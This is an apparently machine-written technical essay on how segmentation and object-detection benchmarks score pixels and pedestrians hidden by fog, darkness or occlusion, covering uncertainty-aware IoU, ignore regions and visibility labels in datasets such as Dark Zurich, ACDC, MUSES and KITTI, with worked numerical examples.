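A semantic segmentation program has to give an output for every pixel, so the tester must decide what counts as correct where fog has hidden a pedestrian. The tester could keep the pedestrian class as the right answer, leave those pixels out of the score, or accept an answer such as "invalid". Foggy Cityscapes keeps the original class, and the benchmark for the original Cityscapes photographs leaves out regions labelled as unknown. Since 2018, several road datasets have accepted "invalid" under certain conditions.

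### Tests that a program is expected to fail

Software testers sort test cases by whether the program should be able to handle them. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) applied this sorting to computer vision. A positive test case is an ordinary input that the program should handle without trouble. A border case is at the edge of what the specification covers, and the program should still return something meaningful. A negative test case is outside the specification, and testers expect the program to fail in a defined way, for example by marking the areas where it has no meaningful value as invalid.

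The researchers adapted their hazard checklist to stereo vision, which left 117 entries, and looked for an example of each in widely used test sets. They found none for 50 entries and published 32 of those, half of them border cases and half negative cases. They class a scene with many airborne particles in one half as a border case, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves that obscures the whole scene as a negative one. They note that the distinction sometimes depends on the application, since not every system has to work in rain or snow. A fogged street could therefore be a negative case for a parking aid and a border case for a driverless taxi, regardless of whether a person can make out the street.

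Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, explains why a test set needs negative cases. If every test expects an ordinary answer, guessing can never score worse than reporting a failure, and it will sometimes score better. For example, a network that labels every black pixel "road" will be right whenever the pixel does show road, but a reported failure will always be marked wrong.

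*WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) included negative cases in a public segmentation benchmark. Its test set has 141 positive images from dashcam videos and 15 negative ones. Five of the negative images are altered street scenes, such as one turned upside down and one with inverted colours. Five show noise or nothing in particular, such as a close-up of a white wall, and five show unsuitable subjects, such as an aquarium and an anthill.

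If "invalid" were the only right answer for a negative image, a program would be marked wrong even where it labeled the image correctly. The researchers thought this too crude, because people can still label the road and sky in an upside-down image of a street. They therefore accept either the correct class or "invalid" for any pixel whose class is unambiguous.

The researchers measured three networks by intersection over union (IoU), the usual score for segmentation. For each class, IoU divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the annotators assign to the class. Mean IoU is the average over all classes. A network trained on about 3,000 photographs from the varied Mapillary collection scored a mean IoU of 27.4% on the benchmark and 12.9% on the negative images. Training on all 18,000 Mapillary training images raised the benchmark score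 only slightly, to 29.8%, but more than doubled the score on negative images, to 27.4%. With only 15 negative images, this is weak evidence, and the gain may come from labelling the altered streets more accurately rather than from marking parts of them as unrecognizable. The networks' confidence was clearly lower on altered and unsuitable images, and the researchers suggest that a system could use this to suppress its output.

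WildDash records each hazard once per image, as absent, low or high. This is too coarse for a street where fog hides the far kerb but not the near one.

### Labelling what the night hides

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, moved the question from images to regions. They use "invalid" for a region whose content people can't determine from the image. For their data set, Dark Zurich, they drove the same routes by day and by night and had people annotate 201 of the night photographs in two steps:

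1. The annotator sees only the night photograph. She marks the parts that she can "unquestionably" assign to one of 19 classes or identify as something outside them. The rest is invalid.
2. She then receives a daytime photograph taken from nearly the same position, which the researchers found by matching GPS readings. With its help she gives classes to the night photograph, including as much of the invalid part as she can. The invalid mark stays.

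A black patch can thus have the class "building" and also be marked "invalid". For generated images, the class is called a scene label and the mark a visibility label.

The two camera positions never match exactly, so annotators drew boundaries cautiously in the dark regions and left gaps where they were unsure. They assigned no class to parts that stayed unclear even with the daytime photograph, and the benchmark ignores those parts.

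The daytime photograph also prevents labelling errors. The researchers inspected the 345 night images in BDD100K, a large driving data set annotated without daytime photographs, and found severe errors in about 70% of them. The errors were worst in dark regions, where annotators had often labelled the sky as a building.

Of the 366.8 million pixels with a class in Dark Zurich, annotators marked 90.2 million (24.6%) as invalid. If the annotators worked at the camera's full resolution, the 201 images contain about 417 million pixels, so roughly 50 million have no class. Some of these show objects outside the 19 classes, and others remained unclear even by day. The share of all pixels that people couldn't make out at night is therefore between 22% and 34%.

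To check consistency, two people annotated each of 20 images. They agreed on the class of 93.5% of the labelled pixels and on the invalid mark for 95%. The second figure overstates their agreement a little because most pixels are clear. Two people who each marked a random quarter of the pixels would agree on about 63% by chance. If the 20 images were typical, 95% agreement means that the overlap between the two invalid areas was about 82% of their combined area. Annotators therefore agreed well on which regions were unreadable, but less well on their boundaries.

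### A score that accepts "invalid"

Sakaridis and colleagues call their score uncertainty-aware intersection over union (UIoU). For a class *c* such as "pedestrian", it sorts pixels into five sets:

- **True positives (TP)** belong to *c*, and the network labels them *c*.
- **False positives (FP)** don't belong to *c*, but the network labels them *c*.
- **False negatives (FN)** belong to *c*, but the network gives them another class.
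- **True invalids (TI)** belong to *c*, the network declares them invalid, and people couldn't make them out.
- **False invalids (FI)** belong to *c* and the network declares them invalid, but people could make them out.

The score is

$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

If a network never outputs "invalid", TI and FI are zero and the formula reduces to ordinary IoU. WildDash already accepted either answer for an unreadable pixel. The formula's new term, the false invalid (FI), penalizes a network for answering "invalid" on hard pixels that people can identify.

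Suppose the photographs contain 1,000 pedestrian pixels, of which people can make out 600. A network gets those 600 right and wrongly labels 50 other pixels "pedestrian". If it guesses at the 400 hidden pixels and gets 300 wrong, it has 700 true positives, 300 false negatives and 50 false positives, and scores 700/1,050, or 67%. If it labels the 400 invalid instead, it scores (600 + 400)/1,050, or 95%. A network that labels every pixel invalid has no false positives, but it is wrong about the 600 visible pedestrian pixels and scores 400/1,000, or 40%.

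The table compares UIoU with two simpler ways of scoring the same answers. Ordinary IoU counts "invalid" as a miss, and the score in the middle column leaves out the 400 hidden pixels.

| Network's answer | Ordinary IoU | Hidden pixels left out | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, 300 of the 400 wrong | 67% | 92% | 67% |
| Guesses, all 400 right | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Declares the 400 invalid | 57% | 92% | 95% |
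| Declares everything invalid | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Ordinary IoU scores a network that guesses at hidden pixels above a cautious one that doesn't. Excluding those pixels gives the two equal scores, so the test can't detect a network that invents things in dark areas. Of the three measures, only UIoU scores the cautious network higher.

The formula also implies that a network should answer "invalid" if, for example, it estimates a 50% chance that its best guess is right and a 70% chance that people can't make out the pixel. To score well, it must therefore estimate what people can see as well as what is there. When the tester averages over classes, a wrong class also lowers the score more than a wrong "invalid". Calling a clear pedestrian pixel "road" lowers both the pedestrian and road scores, while calling it "invalid" lowers only the pedestrian score.

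Most segmentation networks have no "invalid" output, but they give each class a probability, and the highest serves as the network's confidence. The tester picks a threshold and treats every pixel with confidence below it as invalid. Sakaridis and colleagues prove that a threshold always raises the score of a class if it separates all the unreadable pixels from all the clear ones and the network made at least one mistake about that class in an unreadable region. Such a threshold creates no false invalids, and it turns mistakes in unreadable regions into true invalids or removes them.

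Real networks don't separate the pixels so neatly. On Dark Zurich, the best confidence threshold raised the scores of four networks by two to three points over their ordinary IoU. Ordinary confidence therefore contains some information about visibility, even though none of the four had learned to distinguish readable from unreadable regions.

### Fog, rain and snow

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) extended the method to 4,006 photographs, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Professional annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each. In the second stage, they could use the video the photograph came from and a clear-weather photograph of the same place.

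ACDC also redefines the invalid mask to contain every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, whether the annotator had left the pixel blank or given it the wrong class. The mask can therefore include pixels that the annotator labeled confidently. For example, if fog hides a person and the annotator confidently labels the area as pavement, but an earlier frame of the video shows the person walking there, the label changes to "person" and the pixels count as invalid.

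ACDC also replaces the single threshold with AUIoU, the average of UIoU over many thresholds. The network must supply a confidence between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the thresholds span that range. The table shows DeepLabv3+'s scores with three kinds of confidence. For the four weather columns, the researchers trained a separate network on each condition, and for the last column they trained one network on all of them.

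| Confidence used | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| The network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Perfect (the annotators' mask) | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Knowing exactly which pixels people can't make out raises the network's score by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but by only 1.5 in rain or snow. Even with that knowledge, the network scores only 73.3 overall, so most of the points it loses come from pixels that people could read.

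Using the network's own confidence gave a worse score than using none. Two other networks gave the same overall result, and a network trained on the invalid masks scored 52.0 with its own confidence and 53.0 with confidence fixed at 100%. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that the usual class probability is a poor measure of confidence.

Averaging over thresholds may explain part of the loss. Suppose the earlier network, which guesses 300 of the 400 hidden pixels wrongly, has a confidence of 0.3 on all the hidden pixels and 0.6 on everything else that it labels "pedestrian". This ranking is perfect. The network scores 67% for thresholds up to 0.3 and 95% between 0.3 and 0.6. Above 0.6 every pixel counts as invalid and it scores 40%. The average is about 65%, which is below the 67% it would get by reporting full confidence everywhere. If it reported 0 and 1 instead of 0.3 and 0.6, it would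 score 95%. AUIoU therefore depends on whether the confidence values lie near the ends of the scale as well as whether they are in the right order. A tester who sees a low score should check the best single threshold before concluding that the network can't identify hidden pixels.

*U-SEG* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation, avoids this problem without an invalid mask by using the area under the risk-coverage curve. The tester lets the system withhold its least confident answers, a few more at each step, and records the error in the rest. Only the order of the confidence values matters. Unlike UIoU, however, this measure doesn't test whether a system is unsure where people can't see, only whether it is unsure where it is wrong. A network that guesses "pedestrian" in a black patch with full confidence therefore scores well if the guess happens to be right.

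### Separate people and cars

Semantic segmentation gives two overlapping pedestrians the same class and doesn't record that there are two. Panoptic segmentation also separates countable things such as people and cars into individual objects. A person looking at a foggy photograph may be sure that a blur is made up of cars but unsure where one ends and the next begins.

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) is a data set built for this task, with 2,500 photographs from clear, foggy, rainy and snowy drives by day and night. The car also carried a radar, a lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. Annotators first labelled each photograph without other data. They then revised their labels using the lidar and event data, neighbouring frames, a clear-weather recording of the same place and artificially brightened copies of the photograph. A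 pixel counts as difficult in class if its class changed or stayed unknown. These made up 24.5% of all pixels. A pixel counts as difficult in instance if its class was settled but the object it belonged to was not. These made up 1.5% of the pixels on countable things.

The revised labels contain about one and a half times as many objects as the first ones. Brödermann and colleagues scored the same network against both sets, and it reached a panoptic quality of 58.0 on the first labels and 46.9 on the revised ones. Adding and correcting labels for things that people hadn't made out in the photograph thus lowered its score by 11 points.

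Panoptic quality counts a predicted object as found if its outline and the true one overlap with an IoU above 0.5. It divides the summed IoU of all found objects by the number found plus half the number of false and missed objects. The uncertainty-aware version ignores pixels that the network correctly marks as uncertain when matching objects, then counts them as correct. Pixels wrongly marked as uncertain count as errors. If the network outlines 480 of a pedestrian's 1,000 pixels, all among the 600 that people can make out, the IoU is 0.48, and the test records one missed pedestrian and one false one. If the network also marks the 400 hidden pixels as uncertain, the test compares only the visible part, where the IoU is 0.8, and the pedestrian counts as found. Counting the hidden pixels as correct then raises the IoU to 0.88.

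The final score averages this measure over 256 combinations of thresholds. The network scored 46.9 with confidence fixed at 100%, 44.3 with its own confidence and 75.2 with perfect confidence. The possible gain over fixed confidence is 28 points, compared with 3.3 for DeepLabv3+ on ACDC.

Most of the difference probably comes from the rule for whole objects. If pixels correctly declared uncertain cover more than half of an object that the network hasn't matched, the object counts as found, even if nothing in the network's output indicated what it was. For countable things, perfect confidence estimates raised the score from 31.3 to 71.2. This doesn't mean that a network could find twice as many people and cars by declaring more pixels uncertain. The networks tested are baselines from 2021 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

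### What the score rewards and what it can't test

UIoU gives the label "invalid" the same credit as the correct class in an unreadable region. A network that correctly labels the 400 hidden pedestrian pixels and one that labels them all invalid both score 95%. This is reasonable for catching overconfident networks, but it is a poor way to choose between two cautious ones, because a car would do better with the network that finds the pedestrian. A tester can show the difference by also reporting ordinary IoU for the invalid regions alone.

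Equal credit also means that a network can score points by declaring everything invalid. Its score for each class is then the share of that class that people couldn't make out. On Dark Zurich that share is 24.6% over all labelled pixels in the 201 images. A network trained only on daytime photographs had an ordinary mean IoU of 28.5% on the 151 of those images that form the test set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of images and the mean weights every class equally, while the 24.6% weights every pixel equally. But they are close enough that testers should report the score of an all-invalid output beside the others, just as human-agreement figures for automated validators make sense only beside the score for accepting every image.

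The mask also depends on what the annotators were told. In Dark Zurich they had to be sure beyond question, and in ACDC they had to be conservative at both stages. Both instructions enlarge the invalid area beyond the pixels where annotators saw nothing, so a pixel that an annotator is 90% sure of gets the same mark as a pure black one. Differences in invalid shares across data sets therefore partly reflect differences in the instructions.

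The hardest case for the method is a person or a car hidden by the dark. The daytime photograph shows the same walls and kerbs, but where an unseen pedestrian stood at night, it shows empty pavement. A careful annotator might leave the area without a class, and the benchmark would then ignore it. If she labels it "sidewalk", a network that detects the pedestrian gets a false positive. Sakaridis and colleagues justify the score partly by the danger of missing a pedestrian, but the labelled hidden regions in Dark Zurich must be mostly buildings, roads, trees and sky.

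ACDC's video helps identify a pedestrian hidden in the dark if they walk under a street lamp in another frame. The lidar in MUSES works in the dark, but fog weakens it. In the foggy MUSES scenes, 43.4% of the annotated objects had fewer than ten lidar points on them and 22.3% had none.

### The seed image as the second photograph

If a tester adds fog to a photograph with the standard optical model, the original photograph, or seed image, shows the same instant from the same position, with any pedestrian in the same place. It matches the foggy image more closely than any photograph a car could take on another day, and someone has usually labelled it already.

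The Dark Zurich researchers also generated images for training. They used a generative network to repaint the labelled Cityscapes photographs as twilight and night scenes, and kept the daytime labels. They describe no invalid masks for these images, so the images have scene labels but no visibility labels.

A tester could add the missing half by having people do only the first annotation step on the generated image. In MUSES, annotators spent 4.6 hours on each image, split equally between the two stages, so reusing the seed's labels would save about half that time. Marking what is readable should also take less time than outlining every object. If the fog comes in several strengths, the annotator should start with the thickest version so that she hasn't already seen the pedestrian clearly. Once an experiment has shown how much contrast people need, the tester could also compute the mask from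 the contrast remaining at each pixel.

The expected output for the fogged pedestrian would then be "pedestrian or invalid" where people can't make her out, and "pedestrian" where they can. A network that labels her pixels as pavement would fail in both cases.

This is unfair if the mask depends on what the fog hides. Suppose the fog turns 10,000 pixels the same even grey, with the pedestrian behind 1,000 of them and pavement behind the other 9,000. An annotator might infer from the surroundings that the whole area is pavement. If the tester then applies ACDC's rule, only the pedestrian's 1,000 pixels change their label, so only they count as invalid. A network that answers "pavement" for the whole area is wrong on those 1,000 pixels, and one that answers "invalid" is wrong on the other 9,000. No network can get both parts right, because nothing in the image distinguishes them.

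With a rendered scene, the tester can remove the pedestrian, render the same fog again and show people both versions. If they can't tell which one contains her, the grey area where she stood is unreadable in both, and "invalid" should be acceptable for that area in both. The rest of the grey area needs the same test, with the pedestrian placed elsewhere in it. This works less well for images that a generative network has repainted, because the network may have moved or removed things, making the seed's label an unreliable record of what the fog or darkness hides.

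## Should a detector be marked down for missing a hidden object?

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The test software matches a detected box to a labelled one if their classes agree and they overlap enough, often with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. A detected box with a match is a true positive, and one without a match is a false positive. A labelled object with no matching box is a false negative. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct.

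A segmentation network can mark a fogged patch "invalid" and earn credit for it under the uncertainty-aware IoU, but a detector that outputs only a list of boxes has no way to do this. If it returns no box at the far kerb, the output is the same whether the kerb is empty or hidden by fog, so the tester has to account for hidden objects in the labels.

### Keeping, deleting or ignoring the box

Suppose a set of seed images shows 100 pedestrians and a tester adds fog. Human viewers can still see 70 of them clearly, 10 are borderline, and 20 are invisible. The detector finds 63 of the clear pedestrians, 4 of the borderline ones and 2 of the invisible ones. It also draws 5 boxes where there is no pedestrian.

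The tester can keep the boxes of the invisible pedestrians, delete them, or turn each one into an ignore region, where neither a detection nor a miss affects the score.

| Treatment of the labels | Found / counted | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every box | 69 / 100 | 69% | 5 | 93% |
| Delete the 20 invisible | 67 / 80 | 84% | 7 | 91% |
| Ignore the 20 invisible | 67 / 80 | 84% | 5 | 93% |
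| Ignore the borderline 10 as well | 63 / 70 | 90% | 5 | 93% |

The detector's output is the same in every row, but its recall varies by 21 points. If the tester keeps every box, a detector that sees exactly as well as people do can't score above 80%, and thicker fog lowers that limit.

Deletion gives the same recall as ignoring but turns the two correct finds into false alarms. It does more damage to a detector that is good at using faint traces. Suppose a second detector finds 60 clear, 4 borderline and 12 invisible pedestrians, with the same five false alarms. If the tester keeps all the boxes, its recall is 76%, higher than the first detector's. If the tester ignores the invisible pedestrians, its recall is 80%, lower than the first detector's. If the tester deletes them, its recall is still 80%, but the 12 invisible pedestrians it found count as false alarms, which brings the total to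 17 and lowers its precision to 79%.

Ignoring hidden objects is the fairest way to test how a detector handles visible ones, but the score then depends on how the tester classifies borderline cases. Here those cases change recall by six points, so the tester should report both 84% and 90%. The tester should also report separately that the detector found 2 of the 20 hidden objects, because the main score no longer includes them.

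The size of the ignore region also matters. If it covers only the hidden pedestrian's box, a pedestrian reported elsewhere in the fog still counts as a false alarm, which is right because the seed image shows nobody there. If it covers the whole grey patch, a detector could report pedestrians anywhere in the patch without penalty.

The same problems affect average precision, the usual summary score, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes. If 20 of 100 objects can't be detected, the curve stops at a recall of 80% and the score can't exceed 0.8. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* uses average precision with a required overlap of 0.5, partly because fog makes it hard to place a box precisely. This is a sensible allowance for blurred edges, but it doesn't help when an object has no visible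 edges.

### What KITTI and nuScenes record

The KITTI road scenes include coarse labels for how visible objects are. TensorFlow's catalogue entry lists the codes as 0 for fully visible, 1 for partly occluded, 2 for largely occluded and 3 for unknown. According to *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* (Geiger, 2012), 22 annotators made the 3D object labels, and Mechanical Turk workers supplied the occlusion labels.

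KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) uses these records to define three difficulty classes. Truncation is how much of an object lies outside the picture.

| Class | Minimum box height | Worst occlusion allowed | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

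People failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in KITTI's hard class, which limits recall to 98%. KITTI therefore ranks detectors on the moderate class and gives the hard results only for reference. Keeping the boxes of pedestrians hidden by fog also limits recall, to 80% in the example.

KITTI also has ignore regions, which it calls "DontCare" areas. It added them in July 2012 for "regions with unlabeled objects", according to its news log. Detections inside these areas or below the minimum size do not count as false positives.

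The size rule did not work properly until April 2017, almost five years after the evaluation went online. The software removed labelled boxes that were too small for a class but kept detections of the same size. A detector that correctly found a car 30 pixels tall therefore received a false positive in the easy class. Deleting the labels for the two invisible pedestrians likewise turns correct detections of them into false positives.

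KITTI's occlusion codes record how much of an object is blocked by other things, so they do not change when a tester adds fog to an image. A pedestrian with nothing in front of her keeps code 0, "fully visible", even if the fog hides her, and she remains in the easy class if her box is at least 40 pixels tall. A tester who adds fog to KITTI needs a separate field for visibility.

nuScenes, a data set of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, defines visibility as the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible over six cameras. It stores this fraction in four bins, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 40%. A car with a third of its body showing and a car with nothing showing can therefore have the same label. A tester who wants to ignore only the hidden car has to calculate a finer value.

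Some software derives visibility from the boxes. Chen, Wang and Li (2024) introduce a visibility attribute that relies solely on objects' 3D boxes. Depending on the settings, NVIDIA's *visible_bbox_selector* code treats a box as visible if nearer boxes don't completely cover it, if it meets a minimum size, or only if it meets both conditions. Neither method accounts for fog, because fog does not change the boxes. But NVIDIA's code writes its results to a separate list and leaves the original boxes unchanged, so a tester can later score the same images with the hidden objects kept, deleted or ignored.

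### How much of a pedestrian is hidden

Many pedestrian data sets give each person two boxes, one around the visible part and one around the whole body. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) describes how these boxes are made. In Caltech Pedestrian and CrowdHuman, annotators estimate where the hidden parts are. In CityPersons, they draw a line from the top of the head to the point midway between the feet, guessing either end if they can't see it. Software then builds the full box around that line, making it 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. The visible box's area divided by the full box's area gives the visible fraction, and the rest counts as occluded.

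The data sets group these fractions differently. A pedestrian who is 38% hidden has low occlusion in EuroCity Persons (below 40%), partial occlusion in Daimler Tsinghua (10–40%) and heavy occlusion in CityPersons (35–75%). Two detectors with the same published score for "heavily occluded" pedestrians may therefore have been tested at very different levels of occlusion.

Gilroy and colleagues replace the annotator's estimate with a calculation in three steps:

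1. A neural network locates 17 points on the body, such as shoulders, knees and ankles, and gives each a visibility score.
2. The software accepts a point as visible if its score passes a threshold and it lies inside the person's outline, which another network draws.
3. It groups the visible points into body parts and adds up the parts' shares of the body's surface.

The shares come from the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the extent of burns, adapted for a body seen from one side. The head counts for 9%, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, each half of an arm for 4.5% and each half of a leg for 9%. If a parked car hides both of a pedestrian's legs but leaves her hip points visible, she is 36% occluded.

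The researchers checked the method by eye on 320 images. They also pasted obstacles over people in 200 images and compared the method's results with the share of pixels that the obstacles covered. The method came closer to that share than the CityPersons calculation did, but the comparison isn't fully independent because Mask R-CNN drew the outlines for both the method and the pixel count.

The method is also coarse. It counts an upper leg as visible only if both the hip and the knee are, and a lower leg only if both the knee and the ankle are. Taken literally, this rule would count both legs, or 36% of the body, as missing when a narrow barrier hides only the knees.

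The greater difficulty with fog is that the method needs to detect the person. Gilroy and colleagues report that it misses some people whose outlines closely match the background, and fog makes outlines blend into the background. The tester could run the method on the seed image to measure how much of the person other objects hide, then calculate separately how much the fog hides. A companion paper, *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), notes that nobody had objectively measured pedestrian detection across the full range of occlusion levels.

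The tester also has to decide which of the two boxes a detection must match. Suppose a wall hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian's full box. A detector that draws a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU of only 0.4 with the full box. KITTI requires 0.5 for pedestrians, so the test would record both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although the detector had found her. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars, so the same thing can happen when just over 30% of a car is hidden. The tester can avoid this by accepting a match with either box.

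### Inserting an object changes the labels behind it

A tester can insert a new object into a scene instead of adding weather. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that combine a camera with a lidar. The tool takes a KITTI photograph and the matching lidar scan, finds a free place on the road, and inserts a 3D model of a car. It renders the car in the photograph so that the car covers only things farther away, and removes the lidar points that the car would block. It can insert up to three cars per scene.

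The tool derives the expected output from a metamorphic relation. If *P* is the perception system, *m* the original scene, *o* the new car and σ the insertion, the relation is

$$P(\sigma(m, o)) \approx P(m) \cup \{\text{box of } o\}$$

The system should therefore find everything it found before, plus the new car. The researchers use a soft comparison based on average precision, because a strict one would count every slight shift of a bounding box as a fault.

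The relation fails if the new car hides something, such as a cyclist, because a correct system may then no longer report it. After each insertion, the tool calculates how much of every existing object is hidden and labels any object that is more than 90% hidden as "DontCare". The new car's own box is the smallest rectangle that contains its rendered image.

An object that is 85% hidden keeps its box under this rule. The experiments concerned cars in KITTI's moderate class, which allows only partial occlusion. If an insertion leaves one of these cars 85% hidden, its occlusion code should also change so that it no longer counts as moderate. The hidden fraction should include whatever already hid the object in the seed image, such as a tree in front of the half that the new car leaves showing.

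The tool searches for insertions that cause errors, and half the weight in its score goes to missed objects, with nearby ones weighing more. It counts an object as missed only if no detected box touches its labelled box. In a photograph, the box of the inserted car usually overlaps the box of a car behind it, so the rule, taken literally, would not count the car behind as missed even if the system had overlooked it. In three dimensions, the boxes of separate cars don't overlap, so the same mistake would count, and the search may favour insertions that hide nearly 90% of another car. With this search, the systems missed an average of 108 objects in one detection task and 80 in the other, compared with 72 and 56 when the tool inserted cars at random. These totals include inserted cars and cars that were already there.

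Gao and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, MetaOD, for inserting objects into photographs without physical constraints. It could leave a car hanging in the air or a building visible through something that should hide it. Nobody can justify a label for such a building, because it is both behind the obstacle and in plain view. The researchers also combined MetaOD with TauLim, an earlier tool that inserts objects into lidar scans. The boxes of the inserted objects in the photograph and the scan had an average overlap of just 0.01, compared with 0.82 for their own tool, MultiTest. The two sensors were effectively showing different objects, so no single box could be the right answer for both.

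Inserting objects is also common in training. *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, 2020) combines virtual objects in lidar scans with a visibility map, made by tracing the laser's path to find the space it passed through. Testers can use the same tracing to find which labelled objects an inserted one hides.

### A checklist for hits, misses and false alarms

Any of these choices can change a score, and testers often don't report them. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists 16 aspects that a tester should define. Nine concern a single moment, such as how close two boxes must be to match. Four concern time, such as how to treat delays, and three concern uncertain data.

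Hoss separates the system under test from the reference system, which supplies the correct list of objects. In one of his examples, the reference is a drone that sees a cyclist hidden from the car under test by a truck. Hoss lets the tester count a miss if the car could have remembered the cyclist from a moment earlier, or if its radar could have reached under the truck. The tester may also leave the cyclist out if the car's planning software already assumes that someone could be behind any truck.

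The same reasoning applies to sensors. Counting a miss for an object outside the sensor's view is unfair if the test concerns only the software, but if it concerns the whole system, the miss reflects a real limit of the hardware. In the fog example, 84% is the more useful figure for someone improving the detector, and 69% is more useful for someone who needs to know how many pedestrians a car with this camera would miss.

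In a generated test, the seed image is the reference system, and it shows the scene more clearly than the image given to the system under test. The table applies part of the checklist to the fogged street.

| Aspect | What the tester has to decide |
|---|---|
| Area of vision | Whether to test the detector on objects that only the seed image shows |
| Occlusion | What degree of hiding excludes an object, and whether fog counts as well as obstacles |
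| Labelling | Who decides that a pedestrian is invisible, and whether they see the foggy image first |
| No-test areas | Whether to ignore only her box or the whole grey patch |
| Matching | Whether a detection must match the full box or the visible one, and by how much |
| Missed frames | Whether one missed frame in a video counts as an error |
| Confidence | How confident the detector must be for a box to count |

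Decisions about whether the label and the detection fall inside the tested area can also conflict. If a labelled pedestrian stands just inside the area and the detector places her just outside, a strict boundary produces a miss even though the labelled and detected boxes nearly coincide. Hoss suggests the tester could accept a match across the boundary.

Hoss applied the checklist to the nuScenes tracking benchmark, which tests systems that follow objects over time. nuScenes requires only one lidar or radar point for a labelled object, and it tests camera-only systems even where only the lidar can detect an object. Its instructions tell annotators to use their "best judgment" on some properties of the boxes. Hoss also applied the checklist to an earlier test of his own and found several rules that the publication had left out. One was that the test analysed detected objects only when nothing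 blocked the line of sight to them. Readers comparing the two tests would not have known that they treated hidden objects in opposite ways.

### Credit for a guess

If a tester keeps every box, the detector gets credit for the two invisible pedestrians. Chin and Quinton (2022), in *Dynamic Object Comprehension*, argue against such credit in mixed reality, where a device overlays digital objects on a view of the real world. Their example is a long toy block that looks exactly like a cube when seen from one end. The correct label is "rectangular cube", but a system that gives that answer from this view is right only by chance, so they argue that the answer should not count as accurate.

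They also object, like Zendel, that ordinary scoring encourages systems to guess. This is a reason to withhold credit for finding a hidden pedestrian, but not to penalise the detector for it, as deleting her box does. Ignoring her box neither gives credit nor penalises the detector.

It also covers only images that contain no evidence of the right answer, whereas a detector may find a fogged pedestrian from traces too faint for people to see. With a rendered scene, the tester can check by removing the pedestrian and running the detector again in the same fog. If it still draws a box there, it was probably guessing from the surroundings the first time. If the box disappears, the detector was using information about her. Repeating this for all 20 hidden pedestrians would show whether the second detector found 12 of them through skill or through a habit of putting pedestrians at kerbs.

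### Scores that account for visibility

The simplest approach is to report a separate score for each level of visibility. *PMMA* (2026), a data set of people who use mobility aids, gives average precision and recall separately for objects with no, partial and full occlusion. Its full occlusion group also includes objects in shadow, which a detector may handle far better or worse than blocked objects.

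Another approach is to change how much each object counts. In *WALDO*, Pakdamansavoji, Ma and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate the position and orientation (pose) of objects, often on tabletops. They argue that the usual test sets consist mostly of clearly visible objects, so average scores hide poor performance under occlusion. They propose weighted averages for detection, segmentation and pose that balance the levels of visibility.

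In the fog example, the detector's recall is 90% for clear pedestrians, 40% for borderline ones and 10% for invisible ones. Balancing the groups by giving them equal weight lowers overall recall from 69% to 47%, because the 20 invisible pedestrians then count as much as the 70 clear ones. Without the invisible group, the balanced average is 65%. Weighting each pedestrian by visibility instead, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three groups, raises recall to 87% (65 out of 75). A "visibility-weighted" score can therefore be lower or higher than ordinary recall, depending on the formula.

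A balanced score needs a lower limit on visibility. *STORM* (2025) ignores objects with less than 10% of their area visible when it evaluates detection on the BOP benchmark. This matches MultiTest's cut-off of 90% occlusion, which makes results easier to compare, though the tester still needs the pixel count.

A tester can also score the hidden parts of a scene instead of ignoring them. Yang (2023), in *Parametric Depth Based Feature Representation Learning for Object Detection*, proposes scoring overhead road maps separately for the areas visible to the cameras and the occluded areas. The usual correct answers come from stored maps that include places no camera can see, so a network can raise its score by filling in plausible roads there. The separate scores show how much of its result comes from doing so.

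Some video tests require the system to report visibility. *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (2026) evaluates systems that follow a chosen point through a video and state in each frame whether it is visible. It counts a false positive when a system reports a point as visible but places it wrongly, or gives no answer when the point is hidden. It also scores how often the system is right about visibility. A detector could be tested in a similar way if it returned "not visible" for a place where it had recently seen a pedestrian.

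In video there is also a good reason to keep the box of a hidden object. A person who walks behind a van is still there, and a system that saw her a second ago has evidence of where she is. *iSEE* (2026) tests whether a system can locate a hidden object, comparing the predicted box with the object's full box in the frames where the object is hidden. It averages over low overlap thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.3, because its predicted boxes come from a coarse grid. Even in the last frame before a moving object disappeared, when the predicted box was on the object by design, only 17.8% of the boxes had an overlap above 0.5, so a test at the usual threshold of 0.5 would mostly have measured the coarseness of the grid.

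## Is human sight the right standard, and what should a vehicle do when it cannot see?

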